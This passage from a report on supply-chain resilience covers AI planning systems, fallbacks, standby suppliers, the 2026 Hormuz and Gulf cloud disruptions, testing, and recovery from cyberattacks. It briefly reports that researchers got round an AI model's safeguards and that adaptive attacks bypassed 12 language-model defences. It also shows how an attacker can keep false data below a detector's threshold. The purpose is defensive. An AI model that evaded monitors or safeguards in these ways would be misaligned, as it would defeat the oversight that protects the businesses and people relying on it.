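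Switching only the affected products or site keeps the cost down. If suspicious reports concern 1% of the business by value, moving that part to fixed rules costs about £100 a day, instead of £10,000 for the whole business. The company should also investigate each false alarm to find out who could have caused it. Approved-supplier lists and the two-person rule for bank details should stay in force in every mode, including paper.

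### Government guidance and the loss of manual skill

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, recommend many of these preparations in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025. Operational technology means the systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as a warehouse's refrigeration. Software that only orders stock is mostly outside that definition, but the same principles apply to it.

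The agencies want every AI-enabled process to be able to return to conventional automation or manual work. Operators should set thresholds for switching, such as a minimum level of performance or safety for the AI's results, and their incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies also tell operators to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of true ones. The guidance gives no numerical threshold, so each operator has to do a calculation like the one above.

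Its voluntary guidance also advises operators buying software to ask whether the product can run on their own premises or without a constant connection to the supplier, and to keep control over when to turn off its AI features. The Blue Yonder attack shows why a buyer would want the answer before signing.

CISA and its partners warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend written procedures and training in other ways to check the AI's output, such as separate sensors. Futurism reports a similar argument about food supply chains from Mohammed Alzuhair, a doctoral candidate at Durham University. He says many supply chain managers no longer have to override automatic shipments or step in when records disagree, so few people may know how to fix problems after a cyberattack.

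The argument is plausible, but it includes no measurements of how quickly such skills fade. The Starbucks case shows that staff can still do a simple task by hand for weeks, and the Southwest case suggests that even experienced schedulers can fail when there are too many decisions to make. Training therefore has to cover both the manual method and the volume of decisions staff would have to handle.

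The most direct way to maintain the skill is to use the fallback regularly. Running on fixed rules one day a month would cost the company in the threshold example about £120,000 a year in lost savings, which is less than it would lose in a single day with a compromised planner. Each week, different employees could also order a different small group of products by hand. This would cost less and show how long the work takes, so managers could estimate how many products the paper mode could handle.

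## Keeping alternatives open in suppliers, routes and computing

A fallback system can keep placing orders after the main planner fails, but it can't get a delivery through a closed strait. The company also needs optionality, meaning alternatives it has already paid for, such as other suppliers and routes. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) lists such early investment among the strategies that suit problems where nobody can name every possible disaster or estimate its probability. Wars and sanctions are usually problems of this kind.

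| Form | What the company pays for | What it can do later | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | Storage, spoilage and tied-up money | Keep selling when deliveries stop | It runs out |
| Second supplier | A yearly fee or a minimum order | Move its orders | Both suppliers may buy from the same factory |
| Flexible plant | Extra tools and training | Make a different product | It adds no capacity |
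| Spare route | Longer trips or reserved space | Ship another way | Everyone wants it at the same time |
| Late commitment | A higher price for deciding late | Choose once the news is clearer | The supplier's deadline may come first |
| Portable software and models | Extra copies and repeated tests | Run the planner elsewhere | The copies may share a login |

An automatic planner can undo arrangements that keep alternatives open. If it is set to minimize average cost and its data include no closures, it will send every order to the cheaper supplier. Managers can prevent this with a fixed constraint, such as always giving the second supplier 5% of orders.

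### When a standby contract pays

Suppose the loss of a supplier would last 30 days and cost £1 million a day. A standby contract costs £500,000 a year and would cover 60% of the loss, which saves £18 million when the company needs it. The contract pays for itself, on average, if the yearly chance of such a loss is higher than 2.8%, or about once in 36 years:

break-even chance = yearly fee ÷ (days lost × daily loss × share covered)

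Managers can't calculate the probability of a war, but they may be able to agree whether it is above or below one in 36.

The basic figure applies if the standby starts at once and charges normal prices. If it needs ten days to begin deliveries, it saves only £12 million and the threshold rises to 4.2%. If it starts at once but its goods cost an extra £100,000 a day, the threshold is 3.3%.

The contract is worth nothing if the standby relies on the same port, software vendor or cloud provider whose failure stopped the main supplier, because that common-cause failure would stop both. If only half the events that stop the main supplier would also stop the standby, the threshold doubles to 5.6%.

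To find such overlaps, the company can list everything each supplier needs between receiving an order and delivering the goods, including the port, the payment system, the order software and whoever hosts that software. Staff can then check, for each item, whether losing it would stop both suppliers.

Backup capacity can also fall short when other customers need it at the same time. A supplier might promise the same spare capacity to four companies that use the same port, and all four will ask for it when that port closes. A company's contract should reserve a stated amount of capacity for that company alone.

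### Jordan and Graves on well-placed flexibility

William Jordan and Stephen Graves showed in *Principles on the benefits of manufacturing process flexibility* (1995) that a little flexibility in the right places gives most of the benefit of having every factory able to make every product. In their best-known design, each factory makes two products, and the overlaps join all factories and products into one closed chain.

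It matters which products each factory makes. For example, four factories can each make 100 units a week, and there are four products. In a chain, factory 1 makes products A and B, factory 2 makes B and C, factory 3 makes C and D, and factory 4 makes D and A. In two separate pairs, factories 1 and 2 both make A and B, and factories 3 and 4 both make C and D.

In the sales column below, weekly demand for each product is equally likely to be 50 or 150 units, independent of demand for the other products. In the shortage column, demand is a steady 80 units per product and the company loses one factory.

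| Design | Factory-product combinations | Average weekly sales | Weekly shortage after losing a factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One product per factory | 4 | 300 | 80 |
| Two separate pairs | 8 | 350 | 60 |
| Closed chain | 8 | 362.5 | 20 |
| Every factory makes everything | 16 | 362.5 | 20 |

When A and B are both popular, the separate pairs fail because factories 3 and 4 can't use their spare capacity to make either product. In the chain, factory 4 makes only A, factory 2 makes only B, and factory 1 splits its time between them. Factory 3 can make all the C and D that customers want.

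The chain matches full flexibility here because the network is so small. In larger networks, it usually performs slightly worse than full flexibility. *Optimal Design of Process Flexibility for General Production Systems* (2018) cites later papers on how well the chain performs and whether it is the best design.

Flexibility only moves existing capacity around. The chain copes with a lost factory because the other three each have 20 units to spare. If demand were 100 units per product, losing a factory would leave every design in the table 100 units short.

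An opponent can also choose which factories to disable. In the chain, losing factories 1 and 2 stops production of product B, because no other factory makes it. With full flexibility, the total shortage would be the same, but the company could still make some of each product. The company should therefore equip a third factory to make any product that customers can't do without.

Distribution networks also show diminishing returns from flexibility. *Adapting to Disruptions* (2023) modelled a real distribution system, giving distributors more and more freedom to send goods along alternative paths. Beyond a certain point, extra flexibility no longer reduced shortages. Goods also passed through more distributors, which took longer and could raise handling costs.

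### Time to survive and time to recover

David Simchi-Levi, a supply chain researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares time-to-recover with time-to-survive. Time-to-recover is how long a lost supplier, factory or route takes to work again. Time-to-survive is how long the company can keep serving its customers without it. If time-to-survive is longer, the company loses no sales. Otherwise, it has to cover the days between the two.

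The comparison needs no estimate of how likely the loss is, so it suits deliberate attacks. The hypothetical grocery distribution centre ships 20,000 chilled cases a day and holds 60,000, so it can survive for three days if all its chilled deliveries stop. A standby supplier that provides 60% of normal deliveries from the first day extends this to 7.5 days, because stock then falls by only 8,000 cases a day.

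If the standby takes two days to start, the centre survives for only 4.5 days. The centre would need 24,000 more cases in stock to make up for the delay, so rehearsing the start may be cheaper than a larger cold store.

Time-to-recover is harder to pin down, because it often depends on events that the company doesn't control.

### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

By mid-March, the war had almost emptied the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about 138 ships a day. According to MarineLink's *Shipping Companies Turn Down US-Guided Military Transit Through Hormuz* (2026), Iranian forces mined the central lanes that ships had used since 1968. That left two makeshift routes, one near the Iranian coast and one near the Omani coast, where the US military guided ships.

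An interim deal between the United States and Iran reopened the Strait of Hormuz in mid-June, but traffic recovered only briefly. Avcioglu (2026), in *Hormuz traffic nearly halts as renewed US-Iran strikes rattle energy shipping*, reports an average of 34 commodity ships a day over the next three weeks, with a peak of 59 on 24 June. On 8 July, after new attacks, only 14 crossed. Tan (2026), in *Hormuz Traffic Dips To Lowest Since May*, reports an average of ten a day over the ten days to early September.

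These counts leave out other kinds of ship, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier 138. False positions and silent transmitters make all the figures uncertain, but the reversal is clear enough. A planner that entered mid-June as the end of the disruption would have been wrong within a month. A company should count a route as recovered only after it has worked for a set period, and keep its alternative until then.

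#### How carriers re-planned

Two large container carriers responded cautiously to the June reopening. Germany's Hapag-Lloyd used it to move its last ships out of the area in late June, after about four months, according to ntv's *Alle verbliebenen Hapag-Lloyd-Schiffe verlassen Krisenregion* (2026). *Maersk Keeps Gulf Restrictions in Place Despite Hormuz Reopening Push* (Schuler, 2026) reports that Denmark's Maersk kept its cargo restrictions and emergency surcharges. Both decisions looked wise after the July attacks, although nobody could have been sure of that in June.

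The Omani route was a poor backup because Iran could threaten ships there as well as on the Iranian route. About five ships were attacked in Omani waters in the week from 7 July, and MarineLink found that shipping companies were avoiding the American scheme. *Hormuz vessel traffic drops 52% as ships switch to defensive routes* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) describes a shift towards the Iranian route and towards sailing with tracking switched off. Attacks in August pushed more ships towards the Iranian side, as Schuler (2026) reports in *Iranian Attacks Push Hormuz Shipping Toward Tehran-Controlled Route*.

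A port outside the strait was not necessarily safe either. JMIC said in March that attackers had repeatedly struck the port of Fujairah, on the Gulf of Oman. It also reported that war-risk insurance was still available, but at much higher prices. A company relying on such a port would have needed to check whether it was within range of the weapons as well as whether it lay outside the strait.

Container traffic fell by about 94% between March and early September compared with a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures in Newsit's *Μόλις 240 πλοία πέρασαν τα Στενά του Ορμούζ* (2026). Eleven of 99 container services in the Gulf remained, ten between Gulf ports and one between Iran and China.

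Companies turned to overland routes or moved cargo between ships in India and Sri Lanka. Newsit reports that the cost of moving a 40-foot container rose from $1,250 before the disruption to as much as $10,000, and that journey times doubled to up to 60 days.

A longer route also raises the planner's stock target, as false delivery notices did in the earlier example. If a company sells 100 units a day and its deliveries take 60 days instead of 30, the planner may order 3,000 extra units at once, at a bad time for the supplier. Staff should agree with the supplier to increase orders gradually, or accept lower stock for a while.

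#### What a spare route costs

Attacks in the Red Sea had already sent many ships around southern Africa instead of through the Suez Canal. In December, Hapag-Lloyd said its planned full return to Suez would free about ten ships (Hürriyet Daily News, *Hapag-Lloyd targets full Suez return in early 2027*, 2026). The company operated 300 container ships in June (PortNews, *Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd reroute India-Europe service via Suez*, 2026), so the remaining detours were using around 3% of its fleet.

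The detours helped keep freight rates high, so customers paid some of the extra cost. Hapag-Lloyd raised its earnings forecast three times in 2026. A carrier may therefore lose less from a closed route than the companies whose goods it carries.

Hapag-Lloyd is returning to Suez in stages and assessing security for each voyage, which keeps open the option of going back around Africa. Because it commits to a route late, a company that ships with Hapag-Lloyd should plan for both journey times until the carrier has chosen the ship's route.

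### The loss of cloud data centres in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, groups its data centres into regions. Each region has several availability zones with separate buildings, power and cooling, so that customers can survive the loss of one. On 1 March, drone strikes disabled two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a site in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute described this as the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

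The separate zones protected customers against a local fire or power cut, but an opponent with several drones could strike more than one zone. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it targeted the Bahrain site because AWS handled American military work there. AWS declined to comment on the claim. If it is true, a grocer with data in that building was in danger because of another customer's work.

On 3 March, Amazon expected to need at least a day to restore power and connections fully, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). By 30 April, it expected recovery to take several months, according to Arab News's *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026).

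On 15 September, AWS said that it could not recover data held only in its Bahrain region or in one of the UAE zones. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, adds that most customers in both regions had already moved, using backups where they had them. It makes more sense for a company to compare its time-to-survive with a range of recovery times, including the case in which nothing is recovered, than with a single estimate. A company that used Amazon's first estimate would have thought it was safe.

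#### Shared buildings and legal limits

Buying from a second software company did not always help. Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other businesses, lost service in the region because it ran on AWS there. Snowflake's outage notice, *AWS* (2026), advised customers with copies elsewhere to switch to them. A retailer with its planner on AWS and its sales data on Snowflake could have depended on the same buildings for both, despite having two contracts.

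The delivery and ride-hailing platform Careem and several banks also reported disruption, although The National could not establish whether the damage to AWS directly caused the banks' problems. There is no detailed public account of a stock or routing planner failing in the strikes, so the effect of the strikes on logistics is hard to measure.

TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* points out that some customers had a working cloud region available abroad but could not legally use it, because rules required their data to stay in the country. A company under such rules should ask its regulator in advance whether it may send an encrypted copy of its data abroad in an emergency. A second provider in the same country satisfies the rules, but its data centers may be within range of the same drones.

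The backup of the planner's sales history should be stored the farthest away, because staff can recount stock in a few days but can't recreate two years of daily sales. It also needs its own login, or an intruder who deletes the original can delete the copy too.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A government order can make an AI model unavailable even when every data centre is working. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for every customer, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

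The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) confirms the return, although it came 19 days after the order, not two weeks.

Customers who reached the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer than those who used Anthropic's services. InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026) reports analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia's warning that using several clouds does not protect a company from a ruling against the model's maker. The order applied to the model itself, so a company that could reach it through three clouds still depended on a single product.

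Anthropic's other models stayed available, so an older one would have been an adequate standby on this occasion. It would not protect against an order covering the whole company. To guard against that, a planning team needs a model from another developer, preferably in another country, or one it can run on its own computers. Running its own model avoids a remote shutdown but adds hardware and maintenance costs.

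Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies can have built a planning system around it. Although the case is good evidence of how quickly a model can disappear, it gives little indication of how much damage that would do to a supply chain.

#### What changing models costs in re-testing

The restored model was also slightly different. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a new safety filter blocks the reported technique but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Blocked requests go to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. A planning agent that writes code to analyse sales could therefore get some of its answers from a different model, even though the company using it had changed nothing. The team should repeat its tests after a suspension as well as after choosing a new model.

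Instructions written for one AI model may not work with its replacement. In the Beer Game experiment, costs differed widely between models and even between identical games with the same model, so one successful trial is weak evidence that a replacement will perform reliably.

Suppose a team saves 200 planning situations, including promotions and misleading e-mails, and runs each one ten times. If staff read a tenth of the 2,000 results at six minutes each, one round takes 20 hours. Three rounds, with corrections to the instructions between them, take 60 hours and cost £3,000 at £50 an hour, excluding computing.

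The time it takes to change models matters more than the expense. If the team also lets the new model make recommendations for two weeks before it places real orders, the change may take a month. A team that started on the evening of 12 June would have finished after Fable 5 returned.

Keeping a second model ready avoids most of this delay. If the team repeats the tests four times a year, the standby costs £12,000 a year. In the earlier threshold example, an AI planner saved £10,000 a day compared with fixed rules, so a ready replacement would save £190,000 over 19 days. The standby is worth its cost if the yearly chance of losing the main model for that long is higher than 6.3%. A company with a smaller daily saving may do better to use fixed rules until the model returns.

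If a separate program enforces spending limits and supplier lists, they can stay the same whichever model makes the proposals. The team should also keep its instructions, test cases and past decisions in ordinary files that it controls, so it can give them to a new provider.

### Efficiency against slack

Supporters of efficiency have a serious case against spare capacity. A company pays for it every day, while a competitor without it can charge less. Extra stock spoils or goes out of fashion, and reserved capacity may sit idle for decades.

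Cutting inventory is sometimes worth the risk. Suppose a company that can survive a closure for ten days cuts its inventory by 12%, as in the *Deep Inventory Management* trial. Its time-to-survive would fall to 8.8 days, and in a long closure that costs £1 million a day, the missing stock would cost it another £1.2 million. If such a closure has a 3% chance each year, the average cost is £36,000 a year, so the cut is worthwhile if it saves more than that annually.

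Supporters of slack reply that such calculations rely on a probability that nobody knows and that past records understate. Before the war in the Gulf, a company that judged the strait by how often it had closed in recent decades would have put little money into alternatives. Spare capacity also looks wasteful in every year without a disaster, so a manager who removes it gets credit long before anyone sees the harm.

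How much slack a company needs in a product depends on the gap between time-to-survive (how long it can meet demand after a disruption) and time-to-recover (how long normal supply takes to return). A company gets much more protection for the same budget if it concentrates its slack on a few products with long recovery times and buys it from suppliers that don't share a port or provider. Holding more of everything would waste money on products that another supplier can replace within days. The company should also recalculate the gap when an AI planner reduces stock, because lower stock leaves less time to react.

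### Extra suppliers as extra attack points

Every new supplier or provider gives an opponent another place to attack. Gutfraind and Bier recommend keeping replicas and reducing the number of points an attacker can reach, but these recommendations can conflict. If each supplier has a 2% yearly chance of a break-in that reaches the company, the chance of at least one such break-in is 2% with one supplier, 4% with two and almost 10% with five.

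Having more suppliers makes it less likely that all will stop at once, which helps against sabotage and closed routes. It helps less against manipulation, because a single compromised supplier can send a false report or a misleading document. Using a second AI provider may also mean sharing confidential prices and sales plans with it, which gives thieves another place to steal them from.

The company can add this risk to the standby calculation. If the new supplier brings a 2% chance each year of a break-in costing £1 million, the contract effectively costs £520,000 a year and the threshold rises only from 2.8% to 2.9%. If the break-in would cost £10 million, the threshold rises to 3.9%. The objection is therefore weak for a supplier that only delivers boxes, but much stronger for a software company with permanent access to the stock database.

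A standby supplier doesn't need permanent access to the company's systems. The company can verify the supplier's identity and bank details in advance, then keep its login disabled and its spending limit at zero until a manager activates the contract. Activation adds a step in a crisis, so staff should practise it with a small real order. The same approach suits a second AI model, which the team can test on old records with the prices and supplier names removed.

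## Testing the whole system and judging whether it is ready

A company with order limits, a fallback and standby suppliers still has to test whether they work together. Every part can pass its own test while the whole system fails, because the harm builds up over several cycles of the planning loop.

### Why testing the model alone is not enough

In the running example, an intruder removed 20 sales a day from the records for five days, and the warehouse did not run out of stock until day six. The planner would pass if tested alone, because each order was correct for the figures it received. A five-day test of the whole warehouse would also find no sales lost to stock shortages.

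A test therefore has to last longer than the delays in the chain. When the intruder instead reported 20 extra sales a day, five days of false reports disturbed orders for 20 days, because each of the three companies carried the error forward in its own five-day average. A two-week test would have ended while the packaging maker was still ordering 169 boxes a day instead of 100.

Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Suppose the warehouse switches from a planner that keeps 400 units in total to a fixed rule that keeps 500. The rule calls for an order of 200 units on the first evening. If the 15% cap still applies, the warehouse can order only 115 that evening, and it needs seven days to order the extra 100 units. The rule and the cap both work as designed, so engineers who tested them separately would find nothing wrong.

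Dai and colleagues consider a good model necessary, but not evidence that the system will operate safely. They would judge the whole loop by whether it stays within its limits over a long period.

### The test sequence

The tests run from cheap and harmless to expensive and risky, so it pays to fix what each one finds before starting the next:

1. Replay past shocks in a simulation.
2. Inject false data into the same simulation.
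3. Let an attacker who knows the defences adapt to them.
4. Rehearse the fallback with the staff who would run it.
5. Run a limited live trial.

**Replaying past shocks.** Engineers feed the planner the demand and delivery times from a past surge, port closure or outage. They must calculate the simulated stock from the planner's own orders, not the ones the company placed at the time. Dai and colleagues recommend first defining the limits that must hold and what counts as a loss, then listing the kinds of change that could plausibly happen and setting their size from the worst periods on record. They also recommend reporting ordinary and worst-case results side by side, so managers can see what they give up for the extra caution.

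Engineers can't fairly test the planner on a shock they used to tune it. If they have ten past shocks, they could tune on six and keep four for the final test.

**Injecting false data.** The engineers should falsify the reports listed in the attack map, at first with all the safeguards on. They can then switch the safeguards off one at a time. If the damage is the same without the detector, the detector adds no protection in that test.

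Testers should also try two failures in a row. Dai and colleagues describe how electricity grid planners simulate the loss of one component, allow the permitted corrections and then remove a second component. Warehouse testers could similarly use a false report to force a switch to the fallback, then close the route that the fallback's supplier uses.

A small team plays the attacker. It receives the detector's settings and the order limits, sees the result of each attempt, and may adapt its approach and try again many times.

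Suppose a fixed test adds 5 false sales a day to the warehouse's records. When staff count the stock after two weeks, the warehouse is 90 units overstocked, including goods on the way. A team that knows the cumulative-sum detector's allowance of 5 and threshold of 50 can create a larger surplus by adding 50 false sales on the first day and 5 a day after that. If demand is steady, the detector's running total rises to 45 and stays there, below the threshold, while the surplus reaches 135 units. The 15% cap only delays the surplus, because the planner adds whatever the cap cut to later orders.

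The company might respond by adding a second alarm for any day when sales are more than 30 units from normal. The team would then add 30 false sales on the first day and 25 on the second, and produce the same surplus of 135. Comparing the warehouse's records with the shops' tills would expose all of these attacks, because that check doesn't depend on how the team spreads the false sales. Without this third test, the company might have kept adjusting its alarms.

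### Measuring the damage

The most familiar measure of harm is the service level, here the share of ordered cases that the distribution centre ships on time. The depth of the loss is the service level's largest fall below normal. Time-to-recover runs until service has returned to its set limits and stayed there.

Neither figure captures the total loss. In 2003, the earthquake engineer Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed measuring a community's loss of resilience by the area between normal and actual service:

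area = sum over all days of (100 − service level in per cent)

Suppose a cyberattack cuts a grocery distribution centre's service to 40% of normal for two days, after which service rises steadily back to 100% over the next four. The loss over the first two days is 60 × 2 = 120 percentage-point days. The loss during the recovery is the area of a triangle, ½ × 60 × 4 = 120. The total is 240 percentage-point days, or 2.4 days of normal service. At 50,000 cases a day, the centre failed to ship 120,000 cases on time.

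| Event | Depth | Days to recover | Area | Cases affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service at 40% for two days, then a four-day recovery | 60 points | 6 | 240 | 120,000 |
| The same, but recovery begins a day sooner | 60 points | 5 | 180 | 90,000 |
| Service at 80% for 12 days | 20 points | 12 | 240 | 120,000 |

Shops may cope much more easily with the long, mild shortage than with the short, severe one, even though both have the same area. The company should therefore set a limit on depth as well as area.

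An attack that causes overstocking may not affect service. Five days of invented sales leave the warehouse with 180 surplus units, but every customer still receives their goods, so the area is zero. The problem shows up in the peak order swing, the largest departure from a normal order at each company, which is 36 units at the warehouse and 65 at the manufacturer.

The false-switch rate is how often the monitor moves the company to its fallback when nothing is wrong. A monitor that never switches has a false-switch rate of zero, so the company also has to count the attacks the monitor missed. Dai and colleagues also include detection delay and the workload of human reviewers in this trade-off.

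### What a clean result proves

If the company runs 300 simulated attacks and the system stops every one, the company can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%. If 1% of such attacks could succeed, the chance of stopping all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%.

A handy approximation for other numbers of trials is:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials without a failure

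Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on that rate from 1% to about 1.6%. By the same approximation, a replay of 365 ordinary days with no false switches is still consistent with about three a year.

Even a 1% failure rate may be too high against a persistent opponent. Someone who can make 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

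The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 trials consist of ten kinds of attack, each repeated 30 times with slightly different demand. If each kind either always works or never does, the repetitions add no information, so the company has in effect run only ten trials and the upper limit is about 26%.

Most importantly, the limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. Testing a system with 300 false sales reports doesn't show how it would handle a misleading e-mail or a stolen password. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 defences for language models by adapting their attacks, although most of those defences were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. Fixed tests are still worth keeping because a company can easily repeat them after every software update, and a system that fails them is clearly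 not ready.

### Rehearsing with real staff

A simulation leaves out the people an opponent would try to deceive. The U.S. Coast Guard reports that when its cyber protection teams tested maritime operators in 2025, they got in 53% of the time with simple phishing (fake messages that trick people into giving access). The team playing the opponent should therefore be allowed to phish staff, under rules managers have agreed to beforehand.

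A written fallback plan is weak evidence of readiness until staff have used it at full volume. According to IBTimes UK's *Largest US Oil Export Hub Faces Hundreds or Thousands of Daily Cyberattack*, the harbour master's office at the Port of Corpus Christi in Texas can direct ships with two-way radios, binoculars, paper records and hand signals if its computers fail. A useful rehearsal would count how many ships an hour the office can handle this way, including in darkness and poor visibility. A warehouse should likewise have staff work a shift without access to the planner and count the cases they ship.

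#### A cyber exercise at two American ports

The Army Cyber Institute, a US Army think tank, ran one of the better-documented logistics exercises in September 2020. Its report, *Jack Voltaic 3.0*, describes a test of whether cyberattacks on Charleston and Savannah could delay troops and equipment leaving through their ports. Each city had a one-day online exercise. Participants included port authorities, a trucking company, power companies, the Coast Guard and city emergency services.

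The organisers assumed the attackers had already broken in, because many participants, particularly the cities, lacked the resources to keep out a sophisticated adversary. The organisers began with small incidents that grew worse and spread between organisations, and kept the cause unclear for as long as possible. In each turn, players had about 10 minutes to read their messages, 15 to discuss them within their group and 45 to agree on a response with everyone else.

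The institute concluded that a sophisticated adversary could make army units miss their delivery dates by attacking commercial infrastructure and city services, most of which the Army doesn't control. It also found no common standard for declaring a cyber incident, and existing ways of declaring one did not adequately cover attacks that disrupted operations without being catastrophic. Organisations in different sectors needed to communicate more regularly. Nobody had exercised the military's procedure for helping with a cyber incident, so it was unclear how it would work.

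These findings are about coordination. The players mostly discussed what they would do, and the published summary doesn't estimate how many days late a shipment would be. The exercise is still a good model for a planning system, because false sales or delivery notices also begin as small, ambiguous problems. By contrast, *How Coast Guard cyber protection teams train for real-world port attacks* (Stepanchuk, 2025) describes a training exercise that opened with three automated cranes stopping, and the cause quickly became clear. A company's rehearsal should include at least one slow, unannounced attack to find out whether staff ever decide to switch.

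Larger exercises don't necessarily provide better public evidence. *Cyber Europe 2026* (2026), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes a two-day exercise in June with more than 5,000 participants. In its scenario, simultaneous attacks halted cargo at ports and stopped cross-border trains. Reports on the lessons are to follow, but the announcement contains no results, so it isn't evidence that European operators are ready.

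The Army Cyber Institute found that cities lacked the staff to develop such exercises themselves, and a small freight company probably has the same problem. CISA (2023) publishes a template for a discussion exercise at a maritime port, which a company could adapt before it attempts a full rehearsal.

### A limited live trial

The last test has to use real goods, because real suppliers misread orders and real customers change their minds. For the first few weeks, the new system can propose orders while the existing one places them. The company can then let the new system order a small random selection of products and keep a similar group on the existing system for comparison.

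A company can use the limits described earlier to calculate the risk of such a trial. Suppose the trial covers 100 products and the cap limits the surplus of each to 60 units before the detector raises an alarm. If each surplus unit costs £2, false reports about every product could cost up to 100 × 60 × £2 = £12,000 before the alarm. A company that can't afford this should start with fewer products.

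The trial should last for several delivery cycles and include a promotion. A trial without attacks shows only that the system handles ordinary business, so managers can add a few false reports, as long as someone is ready to stop the resulting orders before they reach the supplier. Managers should write down beforehand what would end the trial, such as a breach of the stock limit, because people are reluctant to stop a project that is saving money.

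### The acceptance checklist

Someone who didn't build or sell the system should set the pass marks before the tests begin. Every item needs a dated record from the version that will go into use, and missing evidence counts as a failure.

| Item | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| The attack map is complete | A current map of the site, with a test result for every point ranked high or medium |
| Orders and stocks return to normal | Replays of shocks that engineers did not use for tuning, with depth, time-to-recover, area and peak order swing |
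| Data checks catch false reports | Days to detection and the surplus by then, for large, small and changing lies, and proof that the comparison data comes from an independent source |
| The defences withstand an adaptive attacker | A report from a team that knew the settings, listing its attempts, its time and every success |
| Nobody can talk the system past its limits | Logs of forbidden proposals that the checking program refused, and a list of who can edit the limits |
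| The monitor switches when it should | The false-switch rate over at least a year of ordinary records, with missed attacks and delays |
| The fallback can carry the load | Cases shipped in a full-shift rehearsal, with no access to the main planner |
| The alternatives work | A delivered test order from each standby supplier, a restored backup, and test results for the second AI model |
| The system works in real conditions | Results for the trial products and the comparison group, including a promotion |
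| Someone will respond to each warning | The signal, the threshold, the agreed action, and a named person and deputy who both answered a test call |

A system that fails a test can still be useful with less authority. For example, if the adaptive attacker got past the data checks, the planner could recommend orders, and staff could check them against till records before placing them. The company should repeat the affected tests whenever it changes the model, adds a data source or raises a spending limit.

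## Containing an attack and restoring operations

A system that has passed every test can still meet an attack that nobody tried. The company then has seven jobs to do, roughly in this order:

1. Isolate the affected systems.
2. Freeze the planner's automatic commitments.
3. Run the essential flows by hand.
4. Rebuild logins and core systems.
5. Reconcile the records with physical counts.
6. Clear the backlog.
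7. Return authority to the planner in steps.

Recovery starts with cutting off the intruder's access, because staff can't correct stock records while the intruder can still edit them. Staff then count the stock and correct the records before restarting the planning system, which would otherwise order from false figures.

### Three recoveries compared

NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in June 2017, disabled much of the Danish shipping group Maersk. Cyberattacks also disrupted the British retailer Marks and Spencer in April 2025 and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover that September. No public evidence suggests that any of the three attacks targeted an AI model. They are useful evidence on how to rebuild computer systems and work without them, but not on how to recover after someone has covertly manipulated an AI planning system.

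The table relies on the companies' own accounts, mainly Maersk's *Interim Report for Q2 2017* (2017), M&S's *Half Year Results For The 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025) and the November results from JLR (2025).

| Company | What stopped | What staff did by hand | Time to recover | Company's cost figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk | Systems in its container shipping, terminal and freight-forwarding businesses | Took orders and moved cargo | Two days to take bookings from existing customers, about two weeks to near-normal work | $250–300 million, mostly lost business |
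| M&S | Warehouse systems, online orders, click and collect | Forecasting, ordering and restocking | About six weeks for home delivery, over three months for click and collect | £131.3 million in direct costs |
| JLR | All global systems and car production | Payment of supplier invoices | Five weeks to the first restart, ten to normal production | £196 million in direct costs in one quarter |

The Maersk and M&S cost figures measure different things. Maersk's is the effect on profit, as reported in Fox Business' *Maersk Slides to 3Q Net Loss After Booking Impairment Charge*. M&S's, from its *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026), excludes lost sales. In May 2025, M&S expected to lose about £300 million in operating profit, according to Sharecast News. Profits in its food and clothing divisions then fell by £312 million over the year, partly because of new taxes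 and a packaging levy. M&S recovered £100 million from insurance.

JLR's figure also excludes lost production, which its parent company's finance chief called the larger loss, according to Autocar Professional's *Cyber-Attack Pushes JLR Into £485m Quarterly Loss*. American tariffs and the planned end of older Jaguar models contributed to the £485 million quarterly loss, so it doesn't measure the effect of the attack alone either.

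Outside estimates also measure different things. The Cyber Monitoring Centre's £1.9 billion estimate for the JLR attack covers the cost to the whole British economy, including suppliers. The analyst Lars Jensen calculated that Maersk's shipping line took in $2.9 million of revenue every hour, according to FreightWaves' *Maersk issues update on cyber attack*. He added that many customers would probably postpone their bookings rather than cancel them, so his figure is not an estimate of the loss.

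### Isolating the affected systems

NotPetya crippled Maersk's network within seven minutes and did most of its damage within an hour, according to Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. A committee can't meet that quickly, so someone on every shift needs the authority to disconnect the site without asking first.

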